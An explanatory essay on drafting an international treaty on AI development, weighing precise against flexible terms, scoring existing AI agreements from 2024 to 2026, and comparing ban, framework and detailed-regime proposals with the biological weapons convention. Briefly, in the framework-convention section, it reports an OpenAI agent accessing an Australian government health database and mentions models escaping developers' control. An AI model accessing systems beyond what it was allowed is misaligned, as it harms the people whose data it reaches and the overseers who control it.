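# Precision and flexibility in the design of an international treaty on AI development

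## How treaties bind states

An international treaty on AI development would be a written agreement in which states accept legal limits on how they and the companies on their territory build advanced AI. So far, governments have mostly issued declarations, while researchers and campaigners have drafted much stricter texts.

Training is the most direct thing to restrict. Developers train an AI model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over data, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A treaty could cap that total with a compute limit. Proposals usually target frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. A treaty could also restrict the chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. A limit on training alone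 weakens as research produces algorithms that get more capability from the same chips. But research is harder to restrict, because it may need only a few people and modest equipment, and other states would struggle to monitor it.

Drafters must decide how exact to make a treaty's limits on AI development and how easily the parties can change them. Exact limits are easier to enforce but may be out of date within a year or two. Loose limits last longer, but each state can interpret them in its own favour. Neither kind achieves much unless the states with major AI industries join.

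### From signature to binding law

States negotiate a text and then sign it. In most treaties with many members, a state that signs expresses approval and must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it is not yet bound by the rules. To be bound, it must also ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to it, usually after some domestic procedure. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The states that have ratified become parties, bound by the treaty, when it enters into force. The text sets the condition for entry into force, typically a certain number of ratifications.

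Drafters can also make a treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because some of them have not ratified it. Drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether to include a similar requirement. The treaty would restrict very little without the states that host frontier developers, but naming those states would allow any one of them to block its entry into force.

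Technical material, such as a list of chemicals or a numerical threshold, often goes into an annex. An annex is as binding as the main text, but the parties can agree on a quicker procedure for changing it, so it would be the most natural place for a FLOP threshold.

States can also limit or end their obligations under a treaty. A reservation is a statement, made on joining, that a state does not accept a particular clause or accepts it only on certain terms. A treaty can prohibit reservations. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) traces the usual arms control version to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Under this version, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and it is the only judge of whether they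 have. The clause would matter a good deal in an AI treaty, since a rival's sudden advance is the sort of event a government would cite.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

A treaty can be legally binding and still require almost nothing, so drafters need a finer distinction than binding versus non-binding. Abbott and colleagues, who are lawyers and political scientists, call the legal strength of an arrangement "legalization" and measure it on three scales.

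Obligation is how far a text legally binds the states that accept it. The strongest form is an unconditional duty in a ratified treaty. A state that breaches it owes reparation, whether or not any official meant to break the rule, and the injured states may take proportionate countermeasures. At the other extreme, signatories expressly deny a text legal force, as they did with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe. Many commitments fall between these extremes. The climate convention of the 1990s requires parties to act, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances, and members of the International Monetary Fund promise to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. General international law adds some leeway, because an agreement may stop binding if important conditions change materially. It is unclear how much of this leeway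 a fast-moving technology would create.

Precision is how exactly a rule states what it requires, allows or forbids. A highly precise rule leaves only narrow questions of interpretation. With the vaguest rules, nobody can tell whether a state is complying. The duty in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith" is a well-known example of vague drafting.

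Delegation is how far states let a third party interpret, apply, change or enforce the rules. For disputes, it ranges from political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts that make binding decisions. For rule-making, it ranges from a forum for discussion to an institution that issues and enforces binding regulations.

Each scale can in principle vary independently of the others, but some combinations are rare. Abbott and colleagues observe that states almost never give an institution judicial powers while keeping its rules non-binding.

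An invented example shows how the scales work. Here is one AI rule in four drafts.

- The declaration, in a conference statement: states should promote safe AI.
- The general duty, in a ratified treaty with a yearly conference: each party shall take appropriate measures, with due regard to its national circumstances, to ensure that AI developed on its territory is safe.
- The commission draft: no party shall permit the training of a model that poses an unacceptable danger to other states, and a commission of experts decides, with binding effect, which models do.
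- The inspectorate draft: no party shall permit a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and an inspectorate may enter data centres, measure runs and order a party to stop one that exceeds the limit.

| Draft | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Comparable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7 |
| General duty | High in form, softened by its wording | Low | Low | Vienna ozone convention (1985) |
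| Commission | High | Low at first | High | Early European competition law |
| Inspectorate | High | High | High | World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property |

Suppose a company begins a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a neighbouring government objects. Under the declaration, the neighbour can complain but has no legal claim. Under the general duty, it has a claim, but the claim will probably fail because the other government can reply that its measures were appropriate in its circumstances, and no one has the authority to contradict it. Under the commission draft, the neighbour can get a binding answer, though neither government can be sure beforehand what it will be. Under the inspectorate draft, the answer depends only on the size of the run, which inspectors can measure.

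Without its inspectorate, the last draft would still set a binding, exact limit, but no body would be responsible for applying it. Abbott and colleagues put the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union in this group, along with the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This form suits activities that states can observe for themselves, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A training run inside an ordinary data centre is probably much easier to hide.

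None of the scales measures strictness. A limit of 10^35 FLOP would score as high on precision as a limit of 10^26, but for now it would stop nobody. Abbott and colleagues give an everyday example. A sign that tells motorists to drive slowly may slow them more than a 55-mile-an-hour limit, if they normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less. A treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires of states beyond what they would have done anyway, is a separate property, and a drafter can choose the right level of precision and still get the depth badly wrong.

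### Why states choose hard or soft terms

Hard law, in this vocabulary, means high obligation and high delegation, usually with high precision. Soft law covers the weaker combinations. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states choose softer forms when these solve their problem better, not only when they fail to negotiate hard law.

Binding, precise terms are useful mainly because they make a government's promises more credible. A government that breaks them damages its reputation more and invites more retaliation than one that departs from a declaration. This matters a great deal for limits on AI, where each side would give up something valuable because it trusts the other to do the same.

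These advantages come with several drawbacks. A more exact treaty is harder to negotiate, because governments have to foresee contingencies and agree on each, and each can see more clearly what it stands to lose. States also give up some sovereignty when they accept a rule or an institution. They would give up a lot by granting an inspectorate access to data centres, since those buildings hold commercial and military secrets. Uncertainty makes both problems worse. A state that cannot foresee how a technology will develop risks locking itself into a bad bargain, while a softer text lets it cooperate and learn before it commits further.

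States could make almost any agreement more credible by choosing a formal treaty, mandatory dispute settlement and monitoring, but they often decline to. Guzman (2003) explains this by comparing treaties with domestic contracts. A party that breaches a contract pays damages, so its loss is the other party's gain. A state that breaks a treaty mostly loses reputation, which does little for the state it wronged. Harder terms therefore deter some violations but increase the parties' combined loss from those that still occur. I am inclined to think this argument is weaker for AI limits than for most treaties only where a single violation could do enormous harm, because deterrence is then especially valuable.

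Lawyers distinguish exact rules, such as a speed limit, from general standards, such as a ban on reckless driving. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to use, because the adjudicator and everyone subject to a standard have to work out what it means.

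Suppose a rule on AI takes 100 more days to negotiate than a standard, but each application of the standard takes five more days of expert work than each application of the rule. The rule saves time overall only if it is applied more than 20 times. If AI progress makes it obsolete after ten applications, the standard would have taken 50 fewer days in total. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it means before they act. A ruling that comes after someone has trained a dangerous model is too late, so a standard for AI would need an interpreter who rules before training starts.

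Kaplow distinguishes when a rule's content is decided from how complex the rule is, two things drafters easily confuse. A single FLOP threshold will catch some harmless large training runs and miss some dangerous small ones because it is simple. A more complex rule, still fixed in advance, could also consider the quality of the algorithms or the model's intended use, but these would be harder to measure.

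### Designing for uncertainty

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, offer a more general theory of when flexibility is worthwhile. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to solve particular problems, so differences in design should follow from differences in the problems. They study membership, the scope of issues, the centralization of tasks, control over decisions, and flexibility. Centralization is broader than delegation because it includes even collecting information in one place.

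Flexibility can be adaptive or transformative. Adaptive flexibility, such as an escape clause, relieves a state in special difficulty of a duty without changing the rules. Transformative flexibility, such as planned renegotiation or an expiry date, can change the rules for everyone. Commodity agreements, for example, typically run for five to seven years, after which the members must negotiate again.

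Koremenos and colleagues derive sixteen conjectures from this, and a few bear directly on AI. States should want more flexibility when they are uncertain about the state of the world, meaning the consequences of their own and others' actions. They should want more centralization when they are uncertain about each other's behaviour. AI creates a great deal of both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can say with confidence what a model trained with ten times more computation will be able to do, and no government can easily see what a rival is running. Koremenos and colleagues point out that flexible terms do not reduce uncertainty about behaviour. If an AI treaty were quick to amend but provided no inspection, its parties would still have to guess what the others were doing.

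Another conjecture is that treaties with more member states are less flexible. Renegotiation among many governments is slow, and each can hold out for better terms. Large groups may therefore use other tools, such as escape clauses overseen by a central monitor or a body with the power to adjust the treaty's terms. If the conjecture is right, an AI treaty with wide membership would be hard to update frequently without a strong institution.

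Koremenos and colleagues do not formally derive their conjectures, most of which consider one cause at a time, and they assume that states value future cooperation enough to sustain a bargain. That assumption may fail for AI. If a government believed that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) would gain a lasting advantage over all others, it would value the future rewards of cooperation far less than the gain from cheating once. The treaty would then need verification good enough to catch cheating early, since no amount of flexibility would solve this problem.

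### How a vague rule becomes exact

The commission draft would be imprecise when it enters into force but could become more precise over time. European competition law is the standard example. The drafters of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, banned the misconduct they could foresee, such as price-fixing agreements between firms. They also wrote a general ban on agreements that distort competition, to cover everything else, and left the European Court to apply it. Over time, the court's rulings and regulations from the Community's other institutions produced a detailed body of law. Abbott and colleagues consider many such arrangements virtually as legalized as those that were precise from the start.

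An AI commission could similarly clarify a treaty's terms case by case. It might first rule that a model poses an "unacceptable danger" because it gives step-by-step help with biological weapons, and publish its reasons and the tests it used. Other developers would then know what to test for. After a dozen such rulings, the phrase would have a fairly definite meaning, and the commission could address new capabilities without asking every party to ratify an amendment.

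A commission needs a steady supply of cases to clarify a vague rule through its decisions, and an AI treaty may not provide one. Competition authorities see a great many agreements between firms, whereas only a few developers train frontier models, so the commission would probably have to issue guidance in advance as well. It would also need real authority to interpret the rule. Abbott and colleagues note that when a vague rule has no interpreter, the states it governs usually interpret it themselves, and no legislature can correct a self-serving reading.

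When a treaty leaves general terms to an interpreter, governments cannot know exactly what they are accepting when they ratify it. At the 1998 Rome conference on an international criminal court, the United States wanted to avoid a broad grant of authority, so it pressed for clear and specific definitions of each crime. Exact wording can thus limit the authority that states delegate. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes more generally that precision indicates high legalization but may indicate low delegation. A government that distrusts an AI commission will therefore ask for numerical limits, even if its own experts expect them to become outdated. The Treaty of Rome suggests one compromise, which is to write exact prohibitions for the dangers that drafters can already describe and let an interpreter apply a general standard to the rest.

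### Is this view of law too narrow?

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to “Legalization”*, object that obligation, precision and delegation describe only a small part of law. They see law as a broad social phenomenon, embedded in a society's practices, beliefs and traditions. They argue that understanding a law's influence requires asking whether people regard it as legitimate, whether it fits what they already do, and whether its makers followed proper legal processes. A treaty could rate high on obligation, precision and delegation and still inspire little loyalty.

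If most AI researchers considered a treaty's compute limit arbitrary, they would have little reason to report a colleague who evaded it. An inspectorate that seemed to serve two or three powerful states would meet obstruction in other countries, however precise its mandate.

The best reply is that Abbott and colleagues present the scales only as a working definition. They deliberately leave compliance out of it so that researchers can test whether more legalized agreements change behaviour. Including legitimacy or effectiveness would have partly settled that question in advance. Abbott and colleagues also accept that states comply for many reasons besides legal form, and that a non-binding declaration can, over time, shape what states expect of each other and become law. Finnemore and Toope don't supply a replacement that a drafter could apply clause by clause. Their objection is most useful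 as a warning that states that had no part in setting an AI limit may see little reason to respect it, even if it is set at the right level.

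## Existing AI agreements and the main treaty proposals

In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate. Only five had done so four years earlier, according to UN figures in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier models. Governments have signed or announced several agreements on AI, but the four most prominent set no limit on the size or capability of the models anyone may train.

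### Verbs, definitions and powers

A drafter can learn most of what matters about an agreement from its main verbs and who has to do what. Treaties use "shall" to mark a legal duty, while diplomats write "will", "should" or "commit to" in documents that nobody will ratify. "Commit" sounds stronger than "should", but neither has legal force in a political declaration.

The words after the verb matter just as much. A party that "shall assess the need for" a prohibition, rather than "shall prohibit" something, meets its obligation by making the assessment, whatever it concludes. Phrases such as "where appropriate" also weaken a duty, because they usually let the state or company concerned decide when it applies.

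A treaty's definitions determine what its obligations apply to, and one term in AI diplomacy already has conflicting uses. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Campaigners reserve almost the same word for AI far beyond human ability. If a treaty banned "superintelligence" without defining it, the ban could cover a chatbot under the American usage.

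The last thing to check is what any institution created by the text may do without the consent of the state concerned. It might only host meetings, or it might collect reports, publish criticism, inspect a site, give a binding ruling or order a company to stop. Current AI agreements provide for little more than meetings and reports.

### Four existing agreements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is the only treaty of the four. Its parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the systems' lifecycle, and must adopt measures to identify and reduce risks. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

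The convention's duties are much weaker than its legal form suggests. They apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside it altogether. The convention also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. These exclusions cover most of what a treaty on AI development would restrict. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, but the convention does not require it to adopt one.

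*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September, is a one-page statement by 22 leaders representing 20 states and the European Commission. They want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". The word "mandatory" has little effect because the request is addressed to companies, which cannot require their competitors to test. The leaders also ask UN members to "explore creating" a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This body would have no power to stop anything, and the statement does not define the thresholds.

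Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. It is longer than the Call and somewhat more exact. Developers commit to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. An outsider could check some of these promises, but others are very loose, such as the developers' promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents, but they do not commit to a standing one.

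The fourth agreement is between the United States and China. After the Washington summit, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. Neither the story nor the statements it quotes define an incident or give a deadline for reporting one or a penalty for not reporting it.

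The table scores the four on obligation, precision and delegation.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | High in form, weakened by exclusions and choices | Low to medium | Low: a conference of the parties that receives their reports | Signed in 2024 | Did not sign |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | None | Low | None: asks states to explore an institution | Did not sign | Did not sign |
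| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Political only | Medium in places, otherwise low | None: national authorities oversee developers | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | Political only | Low | None | Agreed | Agreed |

The United States and China have both accepted only the incident channel, which requires less of them than any of the multilateral texts requires of its signatories. This is consistent with their decision in November 2023 to join the Bletchley Declaration, a summit statement that recognised serious risks from frontier AI but imposed no duties. China could not have signed the Council of Europe convention when it opened, because only the organisation's members, the European Union and the states that had helped to negotiate it could sign. Other states need an invitation, which can be issued only after the convention enters into force.

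Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI went further than the American government by signing the Paris Declaration. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Britain and France were not among the original signatories of the Call in September, but both signed in Paris. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. A group of middle powers is evidently willing to sign texts on frontier AI quite often, but few of them host a leading developer, so they give up relatively little by signing.

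### Where press reports go further than the documents

When journalists summarize AI agreements, they often turn suggestions into commitments. In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026), Garekar writes that the Call seeks binding international government oversight of frontier models. The word "binding" does not appear in the Call, which uses the much weaker phrase "explore creating". The article's headline also overstates Singapore's position. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly only that a UN convention of this kind was among the options states should explore. He cautiously endorsed the idea but did not present a draft.

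Reports on the United States and China need even more care, because the two governments have held three summits in 2026 and officials described each differently.

MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the United States and China had agreed at the Beijing summit in May to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful models. TNW, a technology news site, noted that the two sides never produced the signed text observers were waiting for. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", but Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that there is no such standard. MLex may have been right about what officials said in private, but a treaty drafter would have found no agreed rule to build on.

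Before the Washington summit in September, Trump ruled out any move towards guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and he said China wanted the same. The incident channel followed two days later, so the two governments can evidently agree on communication while rejecting limits.

The "minimum guardrails" understanding dates from the US and Chinese leaders' third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Reuters, relayed in Danish by B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), Trump told NBC News that both leaders thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what that level was, Trump said they had not gone into definitions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes this as an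 agreement in its headline, but the article acknowledges that an effective framework does not yet exist.

The Chinese account is different again. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua edited by Xiong (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report mentions no guardrails and no agreement on AI. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) found no specific new AI rules in the Chinese embassy's account either. In the same week Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

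A day later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more definite result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But in the same interview Bessent described the rule both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target would always break the broader version, but might never break the narrower one as long as a human had launched the operation.

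The Shenzhen talks still have some value. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend a principle that China has accepted before. Abbott and Snidal's argument for soft law also applies, since governments can learn from loose cooperation before they commit to more. But the United States and China have accepted that they should talk, and it would be a mistake to start drafting as if they had also accepted limits on AI and only needed to settle the numbers.

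### The case for a short ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argues that countries share an interest in a ban because none of them gains from building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published three months later, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. A treaty that only bans superintelligence suits this argument because it needs only a few articles. Governments would not have to settle how to test models, share benefits or regulate ordinary AI products, so they could in principle finish quickly.

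A commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, proposes that Britain first prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states that want a global prohibition. The advantage is that the coalition could start without waiting for the United States and China. It would still have to win them over eventually, because a ban would have little effect if it covered only states with no frontier developers, which are not about to build superintelligence.

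If the shared-interest argument is right, each state would comply with a short ban out of self-interest, and the treaty could work with few institutions or procedures. Most arms control agreements lack this advantage. Whether a ban would have it depends on how likely governments think it is that they could control a superintelligence, and that a rival would build one anyway.

Suppose a government assigns a score of 0 to nobody building superintelligence, 100 to building it first and keeping control, −100 to a rival doing the same, and −1,000 to anyone building it and losing control. Suppose also that everyone has the same chance of keeping control, and that whoever builds it first pre-empts the other.

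If the government is certain that its rival will respect the ban, it gains from cheating only if it puts its own chance of keeping control above about 91 percent. This supports Miotti's argument, because even a fairly confident government would comply. But if the government is certain that its rival will cheat, it does better by building first whatever the risk, because disaster is equally likely either way and it would rather be the winner if disaster doesn't come.

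Between those extremes, the amount of suspicion a ban can survive depends on how confident the government is of keeping control:

- At 50 percent, the government complies unless it thinks its rival is more than 82 percent likely to cheat.
- At 70 percent, it complies unless that likelihood is above 62 percent.
- At 90 percent, a suspicion of just over 5 percent is enough to make it cheat.

The scores are invented, but changing them wouldn't alter the pattern much. A short ban is likely to hold among governments that fear losing control, but could very easily collapse among those that expect to keep it. Governments that expect to keep control would need strong verification before they could rely on each other, and the provisions for that would make the treaty long.

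Balakrishnan made the most direct political objection. The minister thinks it is too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. A ban on superintelligence is narrower than a halt, since companies could keep selling and improving the models they have. How much narrower depends on where drafters put the boundary between today's systems and superintelligence, and a ban in general terms does not specify that boundary.

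### The case for a framework convention

A framework convention would let states first agree on aims, principles and a standing conference, then add most of the specific duties in protocols. The best-known success is the ozone regime, which started with a general convention in 1985 and added binding limits two years later.

Balakrishnan said in his speech that a durable approach must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models. He compared the institutions AI may need to the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Turkey's president also called for a common international legal framework in that week's debate. Governments like these have little to offer in a negotiation over training limits, because they have no large training runs to give up. A broader convention might attract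 them because it would also deal with access to AI and its benefits.

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues developed the idea more fully in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). Their convention would aim to realise and share AI's benefits, reduce risks on a global scale, and help humanity make legitimate decisions about its future with AI. The third aim is unusual for a treaty because it would have states decide together whether to build certain systems at all. Most existing texts are written on the assumption that development will continue.

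The obvious weakness is delay. Joining a framework convention does not commit states to its future protocols, each of which must be negotiated and ratified separately. If the convention and the first protocol each take three years, models will have changed greatly before any state has a specific obligation. A government that wants to slow the process can also support the convention and then resist every protocol.

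In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two scholars of international law and AI governance, propose a hybrid to reduce this problem. Their convention would have a wide scope, as frameworks usually do, but it would include specific obligations from the start on subjects where states already converge and leave only contested subjects to later protocols. They describe it as imperfect but possibly the most tractable and appropriate option for governing AI internationally.

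The four existing agreements suggest what those first duties could be. Incident reporting is the strongest candidate. The leaders behind the Call want shared reporting of serious safety incidents, the Paris signatories value a common classification of them, and the United States and China are setting up a channel for them. Independent evaluation of frontier models appears in both the Call and the Paris Declaration, but testing before deployment appears only in the Call, and neither superpower signed either text. Human control over military decisions has some support from both superpowers, although Bessent's two versions show that it is far from treaty language.

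An invented article shows what the hybrid would change. It would require each party to notify any affected party within 72 hours of learning that an AI system operating from its territory has gained unauthorised access to computers on the affected party's territory. The rule is short but exact, with a trigger, a deadline and a recipient, and the affected state will often be able to discover the access independently. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. If the agent was running on US territory, the invented article would have required the United States to notify Australia within 72 hours of learning about the access.

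Starting from what states agree on tends to produce duties that demand little of them. A duty to report incidents has little depth, since it leaves every developer free to train whatever it likes. It would be useful mostly because, after two years of reports, governments would know much more about how often models escape their developers' control and could debate a training limit using shared evidence. But if AI advances fast enough, waiting two years would mean that the hybrid's most important duties came too late, even though its early ones arrived on time.

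A wide scope can also deter states from joining. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A convention with a standing conference and an open-ended agenda is close to what he described. China is likely to be easier to persuade. It formally proposed an international AI institution in July 2025, the first major power to do so according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. A wide scope might therefore bring in Turkey, Singapore and China but keep out the United States, which has the most frontier developers. So the specific duties in a hybrid may attract the United States more than the framework around them, especially if American officials can present the incident article as extending a channel they have already agreed to.

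### The case for a detailed regime

The most complete draft so far is a 2025 agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that has long warned about superintelligence. It has fifteen articles. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Other articles require monitoring of AI chips, set up a technical body, and cover inspections, disputes, revision and withdrawal.

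The draft is long because making a limit on training effective requires several other rules. A state could evade the limit by training on chips nobody knows about, so the treaty needs a way to track chips. New chips could come from factories outside the system, so it also has to monitor production. Even with every chip accounted for, better algorithms would weaken the limit, so the treaty needs restrictions on research, which inspectors would have to enforce through interviews and whistleblowers. Each article closes a gap that the others would leave open, so critics who find the draft excessive need to show which gap is safe to leave.

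A detailed text also lets governments predict how a treaty would affect them. A defence ministry can work out which of its data centres an inspector could enter, and a finance ministry can estimate how much its companies would lose. A term like "minimum guardrails" is too vague for either task. A government in the third row of the list above will cheat if it sees even a 5 percent chance that another party is cheating, and only a treaty of roughly this kind could give it enough confidence to make restraint reasonable.

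The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would struggle to attract members. It would require states to give up more sovereignty than any AI agreement they have accepted so far, and the two governments at its centre have agreed on nothing stronger than a communication channel. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They also accept that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective, although they think it would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today. Their best defence is that political will can change very quickly after a disaster or a frightening discovery, and governments in a hurry will use whatever text is ready. That is a reason to prepare a draft now, but it gives little reason to expect states to sign it under current conditions.

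### Must the exact text come first?

One argument for starting treaty talks immediately is that negotiators produce the treaty language, so governments should not wait for a text before they negotiate. Delay also does more harm for AI than for most subjects, because more companies reach the frontier and more money comes to depend on staying there. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), by Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton, holds that the warnings of technology executives demand urgent international legal efforts.

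Historical precedent mostly supports presenting a draft treaty before every article is settled. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the article on inspections left blank, because they could not yet agree on who would inspect whom. They filled the gap by the following January, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. If they had waited to agree on an inspection system before presenting a draft, other governments would have lost months of negotiation on the rest of the treaty.

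The reply is that states cannot judge a bargain whose terms are unknown. This point is serious, and stronger for AI than it first appears, because small details decide which state gains the advantage. For example, two rivals might both sincerely endorse "a limit on training" when one has already trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and the other has reached 10^26. A limit of 10^27 would let the second state catch up, while a limit of 10^26 that let both keep their existing models would lock in the first state's lead. A government that approved the principle without the number would not know which of these bargains it had approved.

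The two positions conflict less when opening talks is treated as a separate step from signing and ratifying. The reply is a good reason not to be bound by an unknown text but a poor reason not to discuss one, since a state that dislikes the outcome can decline to join. The World Health Assembly separated these steps with its Pandemic Agreement. It adopted the main text in May 2025 but decided not to open the agreement for signature until states had agreed an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens.

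Talks do have some drawbacks, however. A government may come under pressure to make its developers pause during negotiations, and a rival can prolong the negotiations to gain time. Negotiators can also spend months on principles that hide a disagreement about numbers. Diplomats usually address this by writing the competing versions into the draft in square brackets. An early AI text might forbid training runs above [10^25] [10^26] [10^27] FLOP and leave the choice for later. Each ministry could then work out how each version would affect it, and a government that could not accept any of them would have to admit it early.

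## Short bans and the biological and chemical weapons treaties

The argument for a short ban on superintelligence depends on the assumption that a few clear articles can achieve most of a treaty's purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are a fairly good test of this. Each bans an entire class of weapon, and almost every state belongs to both. But the biological convention is about four pages long and has no inspectors, while the chemical convention is more than 160 pages long and has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague.

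### A ban without inspectors

Article I of the biological convention commits parties never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons designed to deliver them. Article II gave parties nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use, Article III forbids passing them on, and Article IV requires each party to enforce the ban on its own territory.

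The Biological Weapons Convention contains no list of germs, which has helped it to last. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), analyst Richard Guthrie's record of the current talks, quotes the chair's warning about reports that AI has designed viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I already covers such a virus if someone makes it for a weapon.

If one party to the Biological Weapons Convention suspects another of violating it, the two must consult. If that fails, the accuser may complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The convention does not require parties to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. The lack of an institution also weakens the convention's provisions on cooperation. Article X requires parties to share biology for peaceful purposes, but *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that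 each party interprets for itself what this involves and what counts as compliance.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the convention's official text, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 residents. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach, but they had no right to send inspectors, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western intelligence services. More exact wording would not have helped, because the programme breached Article I on any reading.

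In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol with mandatory declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets, and the talks stopped. The objection about catching cheats has some force, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a government can destroy its bacteria before a visit and regrow them later from a tiny sample.

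Parties put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of August 2026, according to CBW Events, delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the text of the group's draft report. But the group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has also questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider the result in 2027.

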